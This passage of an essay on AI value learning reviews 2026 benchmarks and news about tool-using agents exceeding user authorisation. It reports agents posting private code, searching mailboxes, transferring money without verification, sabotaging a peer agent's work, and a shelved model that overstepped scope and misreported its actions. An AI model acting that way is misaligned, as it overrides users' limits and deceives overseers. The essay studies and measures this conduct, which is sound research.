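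The usual reply is that knowing what someone wants doesn't guarantee acting on it. Barnett quotes Soares's recollection of the older argument, that a machine could of course learn what people value by reading Wikipedia and the hard part was making it care. Barnett accepts that GPT-4's answers don't show that this part has been solved. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour is genuine and will generalise much as a person's would.

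Part of the disagreement is over what "human values" means. Barnett uses the term for the judgments ordinary people would give if asked. If it means extrapolated volition instead, nobody has a record to check a model's answers against.

Barnett's argument also has a gap that remains whether or not a machine cares. He asks for a function that a machine can optimise safely, but accepts one that judges about as well as a person. He thinks demanding more is unreasonable, and he is probably right about an assistant that chooses among ordinary budgets. But ambitious value learning involves searching a much wider range of options, where a few errors of judgment could decide the outcome.

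### How often agents overstep

Barnett also wrote that GPT-4 carries out instructions as people intend them. *Agents*, language models that can use tools to send email, delete files and spend money, now test this claim more severely than conversations did.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code there through the user's account, then returns with the correct fix. No access control stopped it, but it could have completed the task without posting the code, and the user was available to answer questions.

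Zhang and colleagues ran four recent models at low and high reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs, and agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations. Agents completed 92% of the tasks, and 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action. Every task is based on a known failure, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday errands.

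More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate at which agents overstepped, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the one the user mentioned, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% of runs versus 17.6%).

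Agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of the runs. They still overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but consulting the user may not have caused it, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to notice.

In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorised action, so asking earlier might help more than the comparison suggests. But the simulated user always replied and never changed its mind, whereas Maya is asleep and may not know her own answer.

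Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates of unauthorised action. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks designed to tempt them, each with a permitted route and an unauthorised shortcut. In one of their examples, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to make the draft richer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs but took an unauthorised action in 57%. Five Qwen models each completed at least 90% of their runs and took unauthorised actions in 43% to 61%.

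Cao and colleagues sent a task back for revision if fewer than two of eight trial runs included an unauthorised action, so they describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Models that completed more tasks generally overstepped more, partly because a model that does little has few chances to do anything wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed only 27%. Models with similar completion rates could still differ. Two Qwen models each completed about 92% of runs, but one overstepped in 43% and the other in 61%. Most tasks could also be completed without overstepping, since at least one run did so on 86% of them.

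### Who decided what the user had authorised?

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the judgments about what each user would have allowed. Zhang and colleagues based theirs on outside sources that had already treated the agent's action as going too far, such as forum posts, news reports, regulations and research. Language models then turned the cases into precise rules and wrote most of the variants. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks and considered nearly all of them well designed. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with about 97.

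In one disagreement, a user had asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge thought this went beyond an instruction to send dates. The model judge classed the additions as harmless context, because the rule prohibited sending a full export of private records. Both judges had the complete record of what the AI did but disagreed about what the request covered.

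The limits in Cao and colleagues' benchmark have weaker support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them based on its inferences about implicit professional norms, and the imaginary users never stated them. One person audited 20 tasks and found that 12 passed every check and six had a fault in the supposedly permitted route.

One request asks an agent to set up a scheduling poll and to make sure the follow-up suits the team's "usual communication style". The permitted route is to create the poll, read the results and close it, and the agent can't learn the team's style from those steps. An agent that read old messages to learn it would leave the permitted route, though many colleagues would take the request as an invitation to look. Some of the 57% may therefore reflect disagreement about office norms rather than failure to respect them.

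### Misreading a request or disregarding it

The 19.2% figure from Zhang and colleagues includes two kinds of failure. Some of their tasks contain a phrase with two plausible meanings, and an agent that picks the wrong one has misread the user. In others, the permitted route is slower than an unauthorised shortcut, and an agent that takes the shortcut may know that the user would object.

In the other benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the lists of unauthorised actions, then took such actions in more than half of its own runs. This suggests that a model can describe a limit when asked to and still cross it while working on another task. However, the model was looking for tempting shortcuts when it wrote the lists, which is easier than noticing one in the middle of a task such as writing an email.

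Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, come closer to separating the two failures by testing whether agents stop when they should. They used an automated pipeline to build 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. Three people each reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated between 94% and 98% as well designed.

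Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The average across models was about 39% for pairs with ambiguous requests and 36% for those with high stakes. Models acted when they should have 81% of the time but held back when they should have only 59% of the time, and a model's skill at acting did not predict its skill at holding back.

In some of these tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work, for example when two records contradict each other. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and continued anyway. It had the information but may not have recognized why it mattered. That explanation is less likely in a few cases, such as when two models wrote that a required verification step was unavailable and then transferred $500 anyway.

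Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put the limits in writing, which made misreading an even less likely explanation. Two copies of the same model worked side by side on shared systems, and each received a list of its responsibilities. The software allowed either copy to act on the other's work. A program checked each action against the list, so no judge had to interpret the request.

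In the main experiment, Kanchi varied whether agents earned points for their own result or for doing better than the other agent, whether their listed options explicitly included acting on the other agent's work, and whether the benefit of doing so was stated. None of the three models interfered when the list left out those options, although they had the tools to do it. When the options were listed, the benefit was stated and the reward was competitive, the three models interfered in 18, 48 and 52 of their 52 runs each.

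These agents had been told what was theirs, so they probably did not mistake the other agent's work for their own. But the scoring rule was also evidence of what the principal wanted, and it rewarded them for the other agent's failure. An agent could conclude that winning mattered most and that the list only divided up the work. That would be a poor reading of the principal, but it is possible, so even this experiment doesn't completely rule out misreading.

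Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of their 100 runs. Their explanations mostly concerned harm and fairness, and about 28% mentioned whose work it was. The samples were small, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. Still, a model that respects a limit because crossing it would hurt someone might cross a limit that seems pointless. For example, Maya may have good reasons for telling the assistant not to open her brother's emails, even if opening them would harm nobody.

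### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, over a similar problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It tended to go beyond its task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

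The model had meanwhile become better at completing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

These are press accounts of a company's internal tests, and they give no failure rates or descriptions of the tasks. They show that a developer considered the problem serious enough to give up a launch, and that a model can be more capable than its predecessor but worse at staying within its instructions. We can't tell from them whether GPT-6.1 Astra misunderstood its users.

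There is a little more evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An agent that reasons this way has correctly understood what was intended, but finds an excuse not to follow it.

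### What short tasks can show about a person's values

Zhang and colleagues limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and gave each user one fixed intention. An agent can stay within bounds in such a task by following rules that suit almost everyone, such as not posting under another person's name, without inferring how the particular user weighs one thing against another. A perfect score might therefore convince us that an assistant would leave Maya's insurance alone until morning, but not that it had correctly inferred how much her brother's $300 mattered to her.

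The failures don't refute Barnett's main claim that a model can tell us which outcomes are good either, because a model can do this and still act badly. But the failures do weaken the part of his case that rests on what models do in practice, at least when the model has tools and a reason to take shortcuts.

In these tests, agents that could finish a job often missed or ignored its limits. This matters most for the views that a machine should hold back and ask, or should aim at less than Maya's values. Both views rely on the machine to notice the limits of its job, as do written principles for a model's behaviour. The failures don't support ambitious value learning, though, because an agent that disregards a simple limit might also disregard a detailed account of someone's values.

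Software can enforce a limit that people can state precisely. In a second experiment, Kanchi added a check that blocked any action on the other agent's work. In 40 runs per model without the check, the other agent missed an avoidable deadline 15 times with one model and 14 times with another. With the check, it never did. But the check could not stop an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own work to get ahead, because that broke no rule about ownership. Maya could likewise have her bank block cancellations, but no bank can block every cut that she would regret.

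### A test that would separate the two failures

To tell whether an agent misread a user's wishes or disregarded them, researchers need to find out what it infers the user wants as well as what it does. They should start by asking real people to write down, before the test, which actions they would allow. Some of these people should permit an action that others forbid, so that an agent can't do well just by refusing everything.

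The researchers could pause a run just before the agent reaches a limit, copy it, and ask the copy whether this user would approve of the next step. The original would continue without seeing the question, since seeing it might change its behaviour. If the copy answers "yes" and the user would have objected, the agent has misread the user. If the copy answers "no" and the original takes the step anyway, the agent has probably disregarded what it knew.

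The copy's answer might be wrong or dishonest, so the test also needs an experiment. For each task, researchers would randomly assign runs to three conditions. The percentages here are invented.

| What the agent receives | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 20% |
| The request and a reminder to consider what this user would allow | 12% |
| The request, the reminder and the user's actual answer | 3% |

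The reminder contains no new information about the user. If it lowers the rate of overstepping from 20% to 12%, then in about 8 runs in 100 the agent could have worked out the limit but did not use the information it had. The user's answer lowers the rate by another 9 points, which suggests that in those runs the agent had not worked out what the user wanted. In the remaining 3 runs in 100, the agent oversteps even after being told, and getting better at learning what people want would not fix that.

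The division would be approximate. An explicit "no" influences an agent more than a fact it has to infer, so some of the 9 points might come from agents that had already inferred the user's answer. Researchers could check this by stating the answer as a plain fact in some runs and as an order in others. They would also need several runs of each task, because a single good run is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times with each agent (a combination of model, effort and harness), and 24% of the task-agent pairs included at least one unauthorised action.

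Testing for values would take longer. A volunteer could let an assistant handle her bills for six months while she privately recorded her decision about each one. Researchers would check whether the assistant could predict decisions it had not seen, especially unusual ones, and whether it acted on its predictions. If her answers changed with the wording of the question, the researchers would have no correct decision to compare with. They could only score whether the assistant noticed the inconsistency and left the choice to her.
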